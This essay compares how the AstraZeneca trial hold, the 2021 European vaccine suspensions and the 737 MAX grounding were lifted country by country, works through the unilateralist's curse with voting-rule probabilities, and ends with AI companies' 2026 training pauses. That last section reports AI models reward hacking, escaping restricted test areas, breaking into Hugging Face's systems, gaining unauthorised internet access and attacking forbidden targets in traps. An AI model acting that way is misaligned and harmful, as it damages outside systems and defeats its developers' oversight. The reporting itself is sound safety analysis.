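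The American trial also missed a more dangerous side effect, a combination of blood clots and low platelet counts. *Long-Term Safety and Immunogenicity of AZD1222 (ChAdOx1 nCoV-19)* (Shoemaker, Soboleva and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates of 7.5 to 20 cases per million people vaccinated. At those rates, a trial of that size would produce less than half a case on average, and no cases appeared in two years of follow-up.

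The safety comparison weakened over time because participants could find out which injection they had received once they qualified for another company's vaccine. More than a third had found out by the first analysis, and 90.8 per cent by the end. Most of the placebo group then got vaccinated elsewhere, and only 3.1 per cent of the group could be followed for two years while unvaccinated. An earlier restart would have given the trial six more weeks before participants could get another vaccine.

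### The March 2021 dispute

AstraZeneca announced its first American result on 22 March 2021, an efficacy of 79 per cent based on 141 cases recorded up to 17 February. Within a day, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases said in an unusual public statement that the trial's safety monitoring board was concerned that the company might have used outdated information and given an incomplete picture. According to press accounts of the board's letter, more recent cases pointed to an efficacy between 69 and 74 per cent.

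Three days after its first announcement, AstraZeneca published a new efficacy figure of 76 per cent, based on 190 cases. Reviewers then ruled on 14 possible cases that were still open, which raised the total to 203 and lowered the estimate to the final 74.0 per cent.

All three of the company's figures lie inside the final confidence interval, so the dispute hardly changed what anyone knew about the vaccine. The board was still right to object, because AstraZeneca had published the more favorable number when newer data were available. The company lost three days and a good deal of credibility in the dispute, which had nothing to do with the hold.

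### Other reasons the United States fell behind

The US government signed its deal with AstraZeneca in May 2020, but the American trial did not enroll its first volunteer until 28 August, about a month after Pfizer and Moderna began theirs. Starting when they did would have saved nearly as much time as restarting in September.

Another problem was the half-dose error in Britain. Voysey and colleagues found an efficacy of 62.1 per cent in people who received two full doses and 90.0 per cent in those whose first dose was a half dose. Nobody knew for certain why less vaccine would work better, and none of the half-dose group was over 55. Moncef Slaoui, the head of Operation Warp Speed, said in early December that without a clear explanation the results would probably not be enough for approval.

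That made the American trial essential. FDA officials had said in June that they would probably need late-stage data from at least 30,000 people, and the British and Brazilian trials together had fewer participants than that. The agency never ruled out relying on foreign data alone, but on 8 December AstraZeneca executives said that, based on the FDA's feedback, they did not expect authorisation before the American results. If the overseas trials had been larger and their results easier to interpret, the hold might have mattered much less.

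The success of the other vaccines then reduced the need for AstraZeneca's. In November, Pfizer and Moderna each reported about 95 per cent efficacy, while AstraZeneca was still recruiting. Its vaccine remained cheaper and easier to store, but those advantages mattered less in a country that could afford the alternatives and keep them frozen.

### If the trial had restarted on 12 September

The simplest way to estimate the effect of the hold is to shift every later date 41 days earlier, since the American restart came 41 days after the British one.

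| Milestone | Actual date | With a restart on 12 September |
|---|---|---|
| Half of 30,000 enrolled | Early December 2020 | Late October 2020 |
| Enrolment complete | 15 January 2021 | 5 December 2020 |
| Cut-off for the main analysis | 5 March 2021 | 23 January 2021 |
| First results announced | 22 March 2021 | 9 February 2021 |

Forty-one days is a reasonable estimate of the delay, because the results also depended on how long participants had been followed. In October 2020 the FDA had told companies that it wanted at least half of a trial's participants followed for two months after their last dose before it would authorise a vaccine. In the American trial, the median follow-up at the March cut-off was 61 days. A trial needs infections to measure efficacy, and American infections peaked in early January, but a faster wave of infections could not have shortened the two-month wait.

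The FDA took about three weeks to authorise each of the Pfizer, Moderna and Johnson & Johnson vaccines after the company applied. If AstraZeneca had announced its results on 9 February and applied a week later, its vaccine might have been authorised by about 9 March. On 11 March, Denmark suspended the vaccine after reports of blood clots, and Germany, France and Italy did the same within days. If the application had taken two weeks longer to prepare, the FDA would have been deciding during those suspensions.

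American demand for this vaccine was also about to disappear. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine won authorisation on 27 February, and on 2 March President Biden said the country would have enough doses for every adult by the end of May. A month later, Anthony Fauci, director of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, said the United States might not need AstraZeneca's vaccine even if the FDA cleared it. AstraZeneca had its American results by then, but it never won US authorisation and said in November 2022 that it would stop seeking it. Shoemaker and colleagues note that Chile and Peru, the other two countries in the trial, approved the vaccine.

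A September restart would therefore have given AstraZeneca a realistic chance of authorisation in March 2021 that it did not have in practice. The vaccine would still have been unlikely to stay in use in the United States. In April, US health agencies recommended pausing Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six cases of the same kind of clotting, and they would hardly have been more lenient with AstraZeneca's.

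### Deaths, caution and trust

More than 2,000 Americans were dying of COVID-19 every day in early December, and The New York Times warned that a delay of even a few weeks in deploying another effective vaccine could be deadly. Multiplying that number by 41 days, which gives over 80,000, greatly overstates the deaths caused by the hold, since a vaccine authorised in March could not have saved people who died in December.

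A fairer but still generous estimate assumes that the US authorised the vaccine on 9 March, that AstraZeneca had 30 million doses ready, and that 15 million people, or about 4.5 per cent of the population, were protected a month earlier as a result. Around 1,000 Americans a day were then dying of Covid-19. If those vaccinated were at average risk and the vaccine prevented nine in ten deaths among them, it would have saved about 1,200 lives. The true figure would probably be lower, because many of the oldest and most vulnerable had already received another vaccine. At the rates Shoemaker and colleagues cite, the same campaign would also have caused between 110 and 300 cases of the clotting disorder, some of them fatal.

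The United States did have a stockpile. In April 2021 the White House promised to send up to 60 million AstraZeneca doses abroad as they became available, because it had no use for them at home. Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, had argued for months that the FDA should authorise the vaccine on the strength of the British decision. He objected to the FDA's demand for American evidence. Because of that demand, the six-week hold delayed the vaccine itself by six weeks.

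Critics of delay have a stronger example in Britain, where a long hold would have done far more harm than in the US. The MHRA authorised the vaccine on 30 December using efficacy data from the British and Brazilian trials. If those trials had stayed closed as long as the US trial did, 47 days, authorisation might have slipped towards early February. The delay would probably have been shorter than the full 41 extra days, since thousands of British volunteers had already had at least one dose by September. In January 2021 COVID-19 was killing around a thousand people a day in Britain, and by early February the country had given about 12 million people a first dose of one vaccine or another.

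One argument for the hold is that it protected volunteers, but because the FDA eventually allowed the same injections to go ahead, waiting could prevent injuries only if something changed in the meantime. Volunteers did get a fuller consent form and closer neurological monitoring, though India had required both by 15 September. If the US trial had restarted earlier and enrolled 400 people a day, about 11,000 more people would have joined the vaccine group by 23 October. The evidence available in September could not exclude a risk of spinal inflammation as high as about 1 in 1,100, which would have meant ten injuries among them. At the later Australian estimate, the expected number is 0.02.

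The case for the longer hold based on public trust is stronger than the case based on injuries, but it is harder to test. NIH director Francis Collins had presented the stop as proof that the government would not compromise on safety, and many Americans wanted such proof. In a Pew Research Center survey from 8 to 13 September, just as the pause became news, 51 per cent said they would definitely or probably get a COVID-19 vaccine, down from 72 per cent in May. In the same survey, 78 per cent were more worried that approval would move too fast than that it would move too slowly.

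Willingness to be vaccinated then rose from 50 per cent in Gallup's late September survey to 58 per cent in one that ended on 1 November, before Pfizer announced its results. The timing is consistent with visible caution having reassured people, but the surveys can't isolate the effect of AstraZeneca's hold, because the FDA had also published stricter authorisation rules in early October and Johnson & Johnson had paused and restarted its trial.

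Britain's experience suggests that a trial can restart quickly without destroying public confidence. Britain restarted the AstraZeneca trial faster than any other country and was the first to approve the vaccine. In March 2021, after the European suspensions, YouGov found that 77 per cent of Britons still considered the vaccine safe, while most people in France and Germany considered it unsafe. National pride in an Oxford vaccine may explain part of Britons' confidence.

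Jesse Goodman, a former chief scientist of the FDA, told The New York Times that "people need to know what is known and what is not known" so that they can trust the process. By that standard the hold was a wasted opportunity, because the FDA never explained in public what it was waiting for or what it had found. Eric Topol, a clinical trial expert at Scripps Research, thought AstraZeneca had damaged its own credibility by not being open from the start, and would otherwise have been in a much better position. Both criticisms would also apply to a shorter hold.

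### What the FDA learned by waiting

Nothing in the public record suggests that the FDA found a danger that Britain had missed. According to Oxford's draft letter, quoted in Fierce Biotech's *AstraZeneca tipped to restart COVID-19 vaccine trial this week*, the FDA reached the same conclusion as other regulators, including Britain's MHRA.

Because the FDA decided later, it had a chance to see evidence that the MHRA could not have had on 11 September. Some of the sick woman's test results were still arriving in October, and more evidence was coming from the countries that had already resumed their trials. Her illness in September had followed a second dose, and thousands of volunteers in Britain, Brazil and South Africa were now receiving their second doses. If the vaccine did cause such attacks, another case was likely, as William Schaffner had warned. Voysey and colleagues recorded no further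 case in the vaccine group up to 4 November.

The Brazilian trial grew from about 4,600 participants in mid-September to 10,002 by 4 November, which implies about 2,700 new vaccine recipients. Finding no cases among them would rule out a risk above about 1 in 900, but only if doctors had followed all of them for long enough, which they had not. Second doses in Britain and South Africa added to the evidence. The total was still far too small to settle whether the vaccine caused a rare illness, but it did make a common one less likely. The United States could get this evidence without exposing any of its own volunteers only because other countries had resumed their trials first.

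### The Dressen lawsuit

Brianne Dressen joined the American trial in November 2020, after the restart, and received the vaccine. *Dressen v. AstraZeneca AB* (Hartz, 2026), the appeal court's opinion in her lawsuit, describes the injuries she had afterwards as "debilitating". The courts have so far considered only whether she may sue, so no judge has decided whether the vaccine caused her injuries.

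Dressen's case rests on the consent form, in which AstraZeneca promised to pay the reasonable costs of treating injuries caused by the vaccine or the trial's procedures, and said it had insurance for the purpose. The form also included a warning that a federal order might limit her right to sue. She says the company refused her request for care and compensation. She sued for breach of contract, seeking medical costs, lost income and damages for emotional distress, among other things.

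AstraZeneca relied on the 2005 Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act, which protects makers of vaccines and other emergency products from "all claims for loss" arising from the use of those products. In November 2024 a federal district court in Utah let Dressen's case proceed. The court reasoned that using a vaccine cannot by itself cause a breach of contract, and that Dressen was suing over a separate promise.

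At the appeal hearing in November 2025, AstraZeneca's lawyer argued that Congress had chosen rapid vaccine development in an emergency over "the looming threat of litigation", according to Bloomberg Law's *AstraZeneca Argues Right to Life-Saving Vaccines in Injury Row* (2025). Dressen's lawyer replied that the company was claiming a right to recruit volunteers by promising to cover their injuries, then pay them nothing. Courthouse News reported that the judges were sceptical of Dressen's claims. Judge Robert Bacharach pointed out that the Act lists losses such as medical expenses and emotional distress.

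On 23 July 2026 the appeal court ruled for AstraZeneca and held that the immunity also covers contract claims. It sent the case back to Utah to decide only whether AstraZeneca waived its immunity by promising in the consent form to pay. Arnold & Porter (2026), the company's law firm, also describes this as the only question left. The Act's only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. If the district court finds no waiver, volunteers in Dressen's position will have to prove such misconduct or apply to a federal compensation programme, which the form said could pay them only if Congress funded it.

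## When countries can safely restart on their own

Britain let AstraZeneca's trials resume after six days and the United States after 47, and neither decision did the other country much harm. Giving volunteers in Oxford their second doses did not harm volunteers in Wisconsin, and Britain approved the vaccine in December without waiting for American results. Other activities can put people abroad at risk. If a country wrongly resumed work on a dangerous live virus, the virus could spread and kill people in neighbouring countries, however careful their own regulators had been.

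Countries can safely lift a shared halt one by one, whether on a vaccine, an aircraft or AI training, if three conditions hold. The harm from a mistaken restart must stay in the country that restarts. Other countries must be able to shut out the activity and whatever it produces. And an early restart must not push other countries into following before they are ready.

Containment and exclusion can partly replace each other. If the harm stays where it began, other countries have little to shut out, and if it can spread, they may still be able to stop it at the border. Pressure matters even when both protections work, because a government that thinks it is falling behind may lift its own sensible halt.

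### How the 2020 trials measure up

A wrong restart in 2020 would have hurt almost nobody outside the country that made it, because the vaccine's adenovirus could not multiply and so volunteers could not pass it on. It could still have done some indirect harm elsewhere, since a second case of spinal inflammation in São Paulo would have counted as evidence against the vaccine in Chicago too. But countries that restarted later also gained extra safety data from volunteers in the countries that restarted earlier.

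Each country could also keep the restarted trials out of its own territory. Nobody could give a trial injection in the United States while the hold lasted, whatever the MHRA had decided, and the FDA could later refuse to authorise the vaccine. A regulator could easily enforce its decision because the sponsor had to name its trial sites, supply the doses and eventually ask the same regulator for approval. Even India's trial, which at first continued through the worldwide pause, stopped soon after the Indian regulator learned of the illness.

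It is harder to judge whether the early restarts put pressure on anyone. Brazil, South Africa and India followed Britain within three days, but there is almost no sign that their regulators hurried for fear of being left behind. They had little to fear, since a country whose trial restarted late could still read the British results and buy the finished vaccine. The best evidence is that the FDA kept the American trial closed for 41 days after Britain restarted, even though the president wanted a vaccine before the election. AstraZeneca was under more pressure than any of these governments, because Pfizer and Moderna kept recruiting while its American trial was paused.

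### Five regulators and one decision

The risk of a wrong restart also depends on how many regulators have a say and how their decisions are combined. Suppose five regulators are deciding whether to lift the same halt. If the activity is unsafe, each has a 10 per cent chance of allowing it by mistake. If it is safe, each has a 20 per cent chance of refusing it by mistake. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so one regulator's mistake does not affect the chance of another's. The percentages are invented, but the pattern does not depend on these particular values.

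If each country decides for itself, all five regulators must be right to prevent an unsafe restart. The chance of that is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, which leaves a 41 per cent chance that at least one country restarts unsafely. If all five must agree, a safe restart needs five correct approvals, which has a 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, chance of happening. They therefore block a safe restart 67 per cent of the time.

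If three approvals out of five are enough, an unsafe restart needs at least three regulators to make the same mistake. There are ten ways to pick three regulators from five, five ways to pick four and one way to pick all five, so the chance is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086, or about 0.9 per cent.

The same sum with 0.2 and 0.8 gives a 5.8 per cent chance of blocking a safe restart.

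| Approvals needed | Chance that an unsafe restart happens in at least one country | Chance that a safe restart happens in none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 (each country decides for itself) | 41% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 67% |

The best of these voting rules depends on how much worse it is to allow an unsafe restart than to block a safe one. Suppose half of all proposed restarts are unsafe and any restart affects all five countries. Requiring three approvals out of five then gives the lowest expected loss if allowing an unsafe restart is up to about 25 times as bad as blocking a safe one. Requiring four is best if it is between 25 and about 900 times as bad. Above that, requiring unanimity is best, even though it blocks two out of three safe restarts.

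The 41 per cent is the chance of at least one mistake, whether it happens in one country or all five. If the harm stays within the country that restarts, the number of countries exposed matters more. With separate decisions, an unsafe activity would restart in an average of 0.5 countries (5 × 0.1). A single regulator deciding for everyone would be wrong only 10 per cent of the time, but each mistake would expose all five countries, so the average would also be 0.5. If the harm spreads everywhere, one country's mistake exposes all five, and the average under separate decisions rises to about two (5 × 0.41).

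A binding vote would do better than separate decisions even when the harm is contained. If a restart needs three approvals, the average number of countries exposed falls to about 0.04. But countries would have to accept being outvoted, and the calculation assumes that the same decision is right for all of them. A vaccine trial that is worth its risks in a country with thousands of new infections a day may not be in one with very few.

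### What shared data does to the figures

The regulators in 2020 all relied on the same British case file, so their errors were not independent. If the file had left out an important scan, it would have misled all of them.

Suppose that the five regulators all adopt a single conclusion half the time and judge independently the other half. The shared conclusion is wrong as often as any one regulator's would be, so each regulator is still wrong 10 per cent of the time about unsafe restarts and 20 per cent about safe ones, but the combined results are quite different. In each cell below, the first figure is the chance that at least one country restarts when it is unsafe, and the second is the chance that no country restarts when it is safe.

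| Rule | Independent errors | Half shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each decides for itself | 41% / 0.03% | 25% / 10% | 10% / 20% |
| Three of five | 0.9% / 5.8% | 5.4% / 13% | 10% / 20% |
| All five | 0.001% / 67% | 5.0% / 44% | 10% / 20% |

Majority voting works by letting correct regulators outvote mistaken ones, so it loses most of its advantage when regulators tend to be wrong together. Unanimity also becomes a weaker safeguard. In the middle column, all five regulators wrongly approve an unsafe restart one time in 20. With fully shared errors, the voting rule makes no difference because five regulators are no better than one.

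Regulators should still share data, because better information makes each of them less likely to be wrong. If access to the British records cut the chance of wrongly allowing a restart from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, five regulators who simply copied one another would make that mistake 2 per cent of the time. That is far better than the 41 per cent for separate decisions on poorer information, though not as good as an independent majority vote. Regulators could get some of the benefits of both shared data and independent judgement by exchanging raw records early but withholding their conclusions until every agency has decided. They could also look for evidence that nobody else has examined, as the FDA did when it asked for data on Oxford's older vaccines.

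### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe the general problem behind the 41 per cent. Several people or governments can each take an action that would affect everybody. All of them want what is best for everybody, and each acts if it estimates that the action would do more good than harm. Some estimates are too high and some too low, but whether the action happens depends on the highest one, because one actor is enough. The more actors there are, the more likely it is that one of them will do something harmful, even though none is selfish or biased.

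In their model, each estimate is the true value of the action plus a random error. If *p* is the chance that one actor mistakes a harmful action for a beneficial one, the chance that at least one of *N* actors does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, the formula that gave 41 per cent above. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the action's true value is −1, each actor has a 16 per cent chance of getting it wrong. With four actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about half. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar problem in auctions, the "winner's curse", in which the highest bidder may well have paid too much.

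Bostrom and colleagues give a historical example in which both containment and exclusion failed. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did, expecting them to do little harm. The rabbits spread beyond his estate, his neighbours could not keep them out, and they destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues also imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet with sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it but one goes ahead, and the other nineteen cannot shield themselves from the change in global temperature.

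The curse also works in reverse. When any single actor can block a beneficial action, the most pessimistic actor decides whether it happens, as with a treaty that takes effect only after every signatory has ratified it. The 67 per cent chance of blocking a safe restart comes from this version of the curse.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The actors can pool their information before deciding. If they cannot, each can demand stronger evidence than it would if it were the only actor. In one version of the model, an actor should go ahead only if its estimate of the action's value is above 0.54 when there are two actors and above 1 when there are four. The actors can also leave the decision to the group, for instance by majority vote. National laws would not be enough, because the country most favourable to the action would be the most likely to allow it.

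Scientists have lifted a halt jointly before. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. They kept to the agreement until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, which produced guidelines for continuing the research. Countries holding a similar vote would have to decide who should take part. A vote limited to countries able to restart would exclude others that a mistake might harm, including any that had never developed the ability because they thought it too dangerous. A country might also take part while intending to ignore the result if it lost.

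Critics have questioned how often the curse does damage. Hornbein's *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* (2020) notes that Bostrom and colleagues themselves admit history does not clearly favour conformity. Much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries, and Daniel Ellsberg would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had deferred to colleagues with the same security clearance. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that past societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone was a useful correction.

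Freitas-Groff (2017) suggests in *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* that people may already conform about as much as they should by instinct, in which case a deliberate rule would make them too cautious. Regulators may similarly lean towards refusal already, because the public usually blames an agency more for a harm it allowed than for a benefit it delayed. If so, a rule against going first would add needless delay. The argument is much weaker for companies or governments that expect to gain by being first.

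*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse does not afflict all actors as such. A rational actor would ask why nobody else had gone ahead and lower its estimate accordingly. Bostrom and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that real people can do the calculation. A regulator can at least approximate it by asking the agencies that have not restarted what worries them.

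The model fits the 2020 restarts poorly. In the model, everyone's estimate is about equally reliable, so the first to act is probably the one who has overestimated the benefits. Britain restarted first, but its regulator was closest to the case and probably knew more than any other regulator. Its decision also left other countries free to make their own.

The curse also depends on actors making their judgements independently. A comment below Hornbein's post describes a population in which 90 per cent take their opinions from the same guru, so their agreement reflects only one person's judgement. Agreement between agencies that often disagree would be stronger evidence.

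### The suspensions of March 2021

Six months after the trials were paused, European regulators, who were free to disagree, responded differently to shared evidence about the same vaccine. On 11 March 2021, Denmark suspended its use after a vaccinated person died with blood clots. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the whole European Union, said the same day that clots were no more common among vaccinated people than in the general population. Germany, France, Italy and Spain suspended the vaccine on 15 March anyway.

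The EMA concluded on 18 March that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, and several large countries resumed vaccinations the next day. But an overall count of clots could not show whether the vaccine was safe, because the danger was a very rare combination of clots and a low platelet count. On 7 April the EMA decided that doctors and patients should be told of this combination as a very rare side effect. It again found that the benefits outweighed the risks and did not recommend an age limit.

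National authorities then offered the vaccine to quite different groups. Britain and Australia are outside the EMA's territory, but their regulators were examining the same kind of illness.

| Country | Decision | Date in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| France | Resumed for people aged 55 and over | 19 March |
| Germany | Resumed for adults, then stopped routine use under 60 | 19 and 30 March |
| United Kingdom | Offered people under 30 another vaccine | 7 April |
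| Netherlands | Continued only for people over 60 | April |
| Australia | Preferred Pfizer's vaccine for people under 50 | 8 April |
| Denmark | Stopped using it altogether | 14 April |
| Norway | Removed it from its vaccination programme | 12 May |

The EMA could say whether the vaccine was fit for use in the European Union, but each government ran its own vaccination campaign and had different risks to weigh. British officials compared the chance of a clot with the chance of serious COVID-19 in each age group. For people in their twenties, the benefit was close to the potential harm when infections were at 60 per 100,000 people. With fewer infections, the benefit would have been smaller and the clotting risk the same. Denmark had its epidemic under control and other vaccines available, so it could stop using this one with much less harm than Britain could.

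Even the evidence differed from country to country. By early April, Germany had recorded 31 clots in the veins of the brain, nine of them fatal, among 2.7 million vaccinated people, or about one in 87,000. Britain had reported 22 after far more doses. Age may explain part of the gap, because Britain had vaccinated its oldest residents first, while Germany had at first kept the vaccine for people under 65 because there was little data on older people. The British figures then grew, and by 3 November 2021 the MHRA had received 425 reports of clots with low platelets, 73 of them fatal. Britain had given 24.9 million first doses by then.

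Countries therefore made different decisions from the same evidence, and in this case they did not need to agree. A dose given in Germany did not endanger anyone in Denmark, and Germans could be vaccinated without Denmark's permission. A uniform age limit would have suited some countries poorly because their epidemics differed.

Pressure between countries was a problem, but it pushed them towards stopping. Germany suspended the vaccine after new reports of clots in the brain. Italy followed within hours, and the head of its medicines agency, Nicola Magrini, called the choice political and cited the German and French decisions. A government that carries on alone after its neighbours have stopped will take all the blame if something goes wrong, so it has a reason to stop even if its own experts are satisfied.

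### The Boeing 737 MAX

An aircraft can carry the danger across a border. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. A primary cause of both crashes was software called MCAS, according to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA (2020). MCAS relied on a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down when that sensor failed.

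Regulators grounded the aircraft within days and cleared it over a period of years.

| Authority | Grounded | Accepted the corrected design | Passenger flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Federal Aviation Administration, FAA) | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 | December 2020 |
| European Union (EASA) | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 | From early 2021 |
| China (Civil Aviation Administration) | 11 March 2019 | 2 December 2021 | 13 January 2023 on a Chinese airline |

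On 11 March 2019, the day China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA affirmed that the aircraft was safe. Two days later, the FAA grounded it too, and by 18 March airlines had stopped flying all 387 of the planes. The FAA had new evidence that the two crashes were similar, but it was also under growing pressure from abroad, as European governments would be over the vaccine two years later.

The regulators did much of the investigation together. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020), experts from nine other authorities, including China's and the EU's, joined a review of how the FAA had approved the automated flight controls. Brazil, Canada and the EU also took part in a joint board that tested the new pilot training. Their work was complete by 22 September 2020, yet the decisions came months or years apart.

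The American clearance covered only part of the fleet. The FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2020) counted 390 of the aircraft worldwide, of which 72 were registered in the United States. Other regulators were mainly responsible for the rest. Foreign aircraft could also fly into the United States, perhaps from countries that had not required the same repairs. The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020), the notice that lifted the grounding, let these foreign aircraft return at once. But the FAA, relying on Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, said it would restrict their access to American airspace if their home authority did not require the new design or something equally safe.

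EASA spent about 20 months on its own review, using around 20 experts. It required the same changes to the 737 MAX as the FAA but differed on two operating rules. EASA allowed pilots to silence a false stall warning that shook the control column, and it prohibited using the autopilot for certain high-precision landings. EASA's *Boeing 737-8 and 737-9 (MAX) Aeroplanes* (2021) applied the conditions to foreign airlines as well. It also banned a type of precisely guided approach because the failure of one sensor could leave the crew without guidance to stay on course, possibly near mountains.

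EASA's director, Patrick Ky, said the agency had worked "in full independence" of Boeing and the FAA, according to AIAA's *EASA Clears Return of 737 MAX* (2021). That is an exaggeration, since EASA had earlier described working closely with both and was reviewing Boeing's own repairs. But EASA did find a problem that it thought needed a stricter rule than the FAA's. Five regulators reading the same vaccine file could not easily have done that. The extra review delayed European airlines by about ten weeks.

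China took far longer. China Daily's *China aviation authority issues airworthiness directive on Boeing 737 MAX* (2021) reported that on 2 December 2021 the regulator told airlines what changes the aircraft needed but gave no date for lifting the ban. Industry sources told Yicai Global, in *China Issues Boeing 737 Max With Airworthiness Directive*, that before lifting the ban China also required pilots to be fully retrained and the crash investigations to reach clear conclusions and lead to effective improvements.

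The regulator expected Chinese airlines to start flying the aircraft again around the end of 2021, according to Manila Bulletin's *China gives long-awaited approval to Boeing 737 MAX after crashes* (2021), but it took another year. Freed (2023), in *Boeing's long road to the 737 MAX's return in China*, reports that a Mongolian airline flew one into Guangzhou on 19 October 2022. China Southern scheduled flights for 30 October but cancelled them, and resumed passenger flights with the aircraft on 13 January 2023, almost 26 months after the FAA's decision.

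Some of that delay may have had little to do with safety. On 29 September 2022 China certified the C919, a Chinese-built competitor to the MAX. The timing does not prove a commercial motive, and the pandemic had also reduced air travel in China. But a government with the power to block unsafe products can also use it to block safe ones, and outsiders may be unable to tell when it does.

The disagreement was still tolerable because each authority could enforce its own decision in its own airspace. In June 2019, during the grounding, the airline Norwegian tried to fly an empty MAX from Málaga to Stockholm. Germany refused to let it into its airspace, and the crew diverted to an airport in France. Regulators could see an aircraft coming, knew its model and could turn it away, so the FAA could decide without waiting for China, which in turn did not have to trust the FAA's judgement.

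That control covered a regulator's own territory but did less to protect residents who travelled abroad. American passengers were flying on the MAX again in the last days of 2020, about a month before EASA cleared it. A European flying within the United States in January 2021 could have been on an aircraft still banned at home.

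## Who can stop and restart AI training today

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their AI training in 2026, and each decided for itself when to restart. Aviation authorities could keep the Boeing 737 MAX grounded, and the FDA could keep AstraZeneca's American trial paused after the British one had resumed. Neither AI company has named an outside person or body that could have kept its training stopped, and the main AI laws in Europe and the United States do not clearly give anyone that power.

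### What a training run is and why someone might stop it

An AI model such as the one behind ChatGPT contains a huge set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds. Training sets these weights. In pre-training, specialised chips repeatedly adjust them as the model processes enormous amounts of text and other data. The developer then trains the model further, often by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Each RL "environment" is a task with a way of scoring the result, such as a programming problem with automatic tests.

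A frontier training run is meant to produce a model at the limit of current ability. OpenAI's largest run so far used more than 100,000 chips to build GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

A model can do damage while it is still in training, because developers let it run code and use software tools. It may also learn to earn its reward by cheating or taking harmful actions, which Fortune (2026) describes as "reward hacking". *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where cheating was possible. In cybersecurity simulations, the model broke out of its restricted test area and attacked other computers. Anthropic's public models did nothing as severe in the same simulations. A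 fault in the training tasks can therefore be a good reason to stop a run, even if the model has not yet harmed anyone.

Another reason to halt training is what the finished model might be able to do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They want a halt to come before a dangerous model exists, because governments would otherwise have to control every use of it as well as further training.

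Unlike an injection, some AI training can be undone. In February 2026, Anthropic's staff saw signs of reward hacking in a model called Mythos Preview, discarded three days of training and continued from an earlier saved copy. A company can reverse a mistaken restart this way only if the model has not done harm outside the company and nobody has stolen its weights.

### The stops of 2026

The companies' own accounts are the main evidence for what stopped and why. OpenAI described its summer pauses in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). The dates of its autumn pause come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) and The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*.

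| Company | What stopped | Trigger | Length | Basis for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to its RL environments | Staff could not vet new environments fast enough | About a month from April | Repairs and a new certificate for each repaired environment |
| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models intended for release | A break-in by its AI agents in July; signs of dangerous hacking ability in Astra | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
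| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | The same | Until 28 August; no start date given | New safety and security requirements |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments | Unauthorised access to outside computers by its models | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August | Automatic monitoring, with manual review of some environments |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | 20 September to 1 October | Repairs, break-out tests and a ban on live internet access |

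All of these were pauses in the same sense as AstraZeneca's, since the company imposed each one on itself.

In July, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet tools on its research computers. Staff then reviewed each piece of work separately. Some resumed under new controls, and some had to wait for further changes. OpenAI gave safety research priority in the move to more secure systems. A company can restart training one task at a time and hold back the riskiest parts, whereas the vaccine trial resumed as a whole in each country.

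OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. On 18 August, it announced that it would first use smaller runs to study the model's behaviour, test the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that a model behaves as its developers intend and accepts human oversight. It restarted the large run ten days later. OpenAI said the new requirements were in place by then, but it did not publish a pass mark for the run or name the person who approved it.

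OpenAI did publish test results for Astra. In a trap modelled on the July incident, an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack forbidden targets in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but the company designed and ran the test itself. The result is also weak evidence about the restarted run, which was meant to produce later versions of Astra that might behave differently.

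OpenAI's rule for stopping is much clearer than its rule for restarting. If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. OpenAI announced no matching test for ending such a pause.

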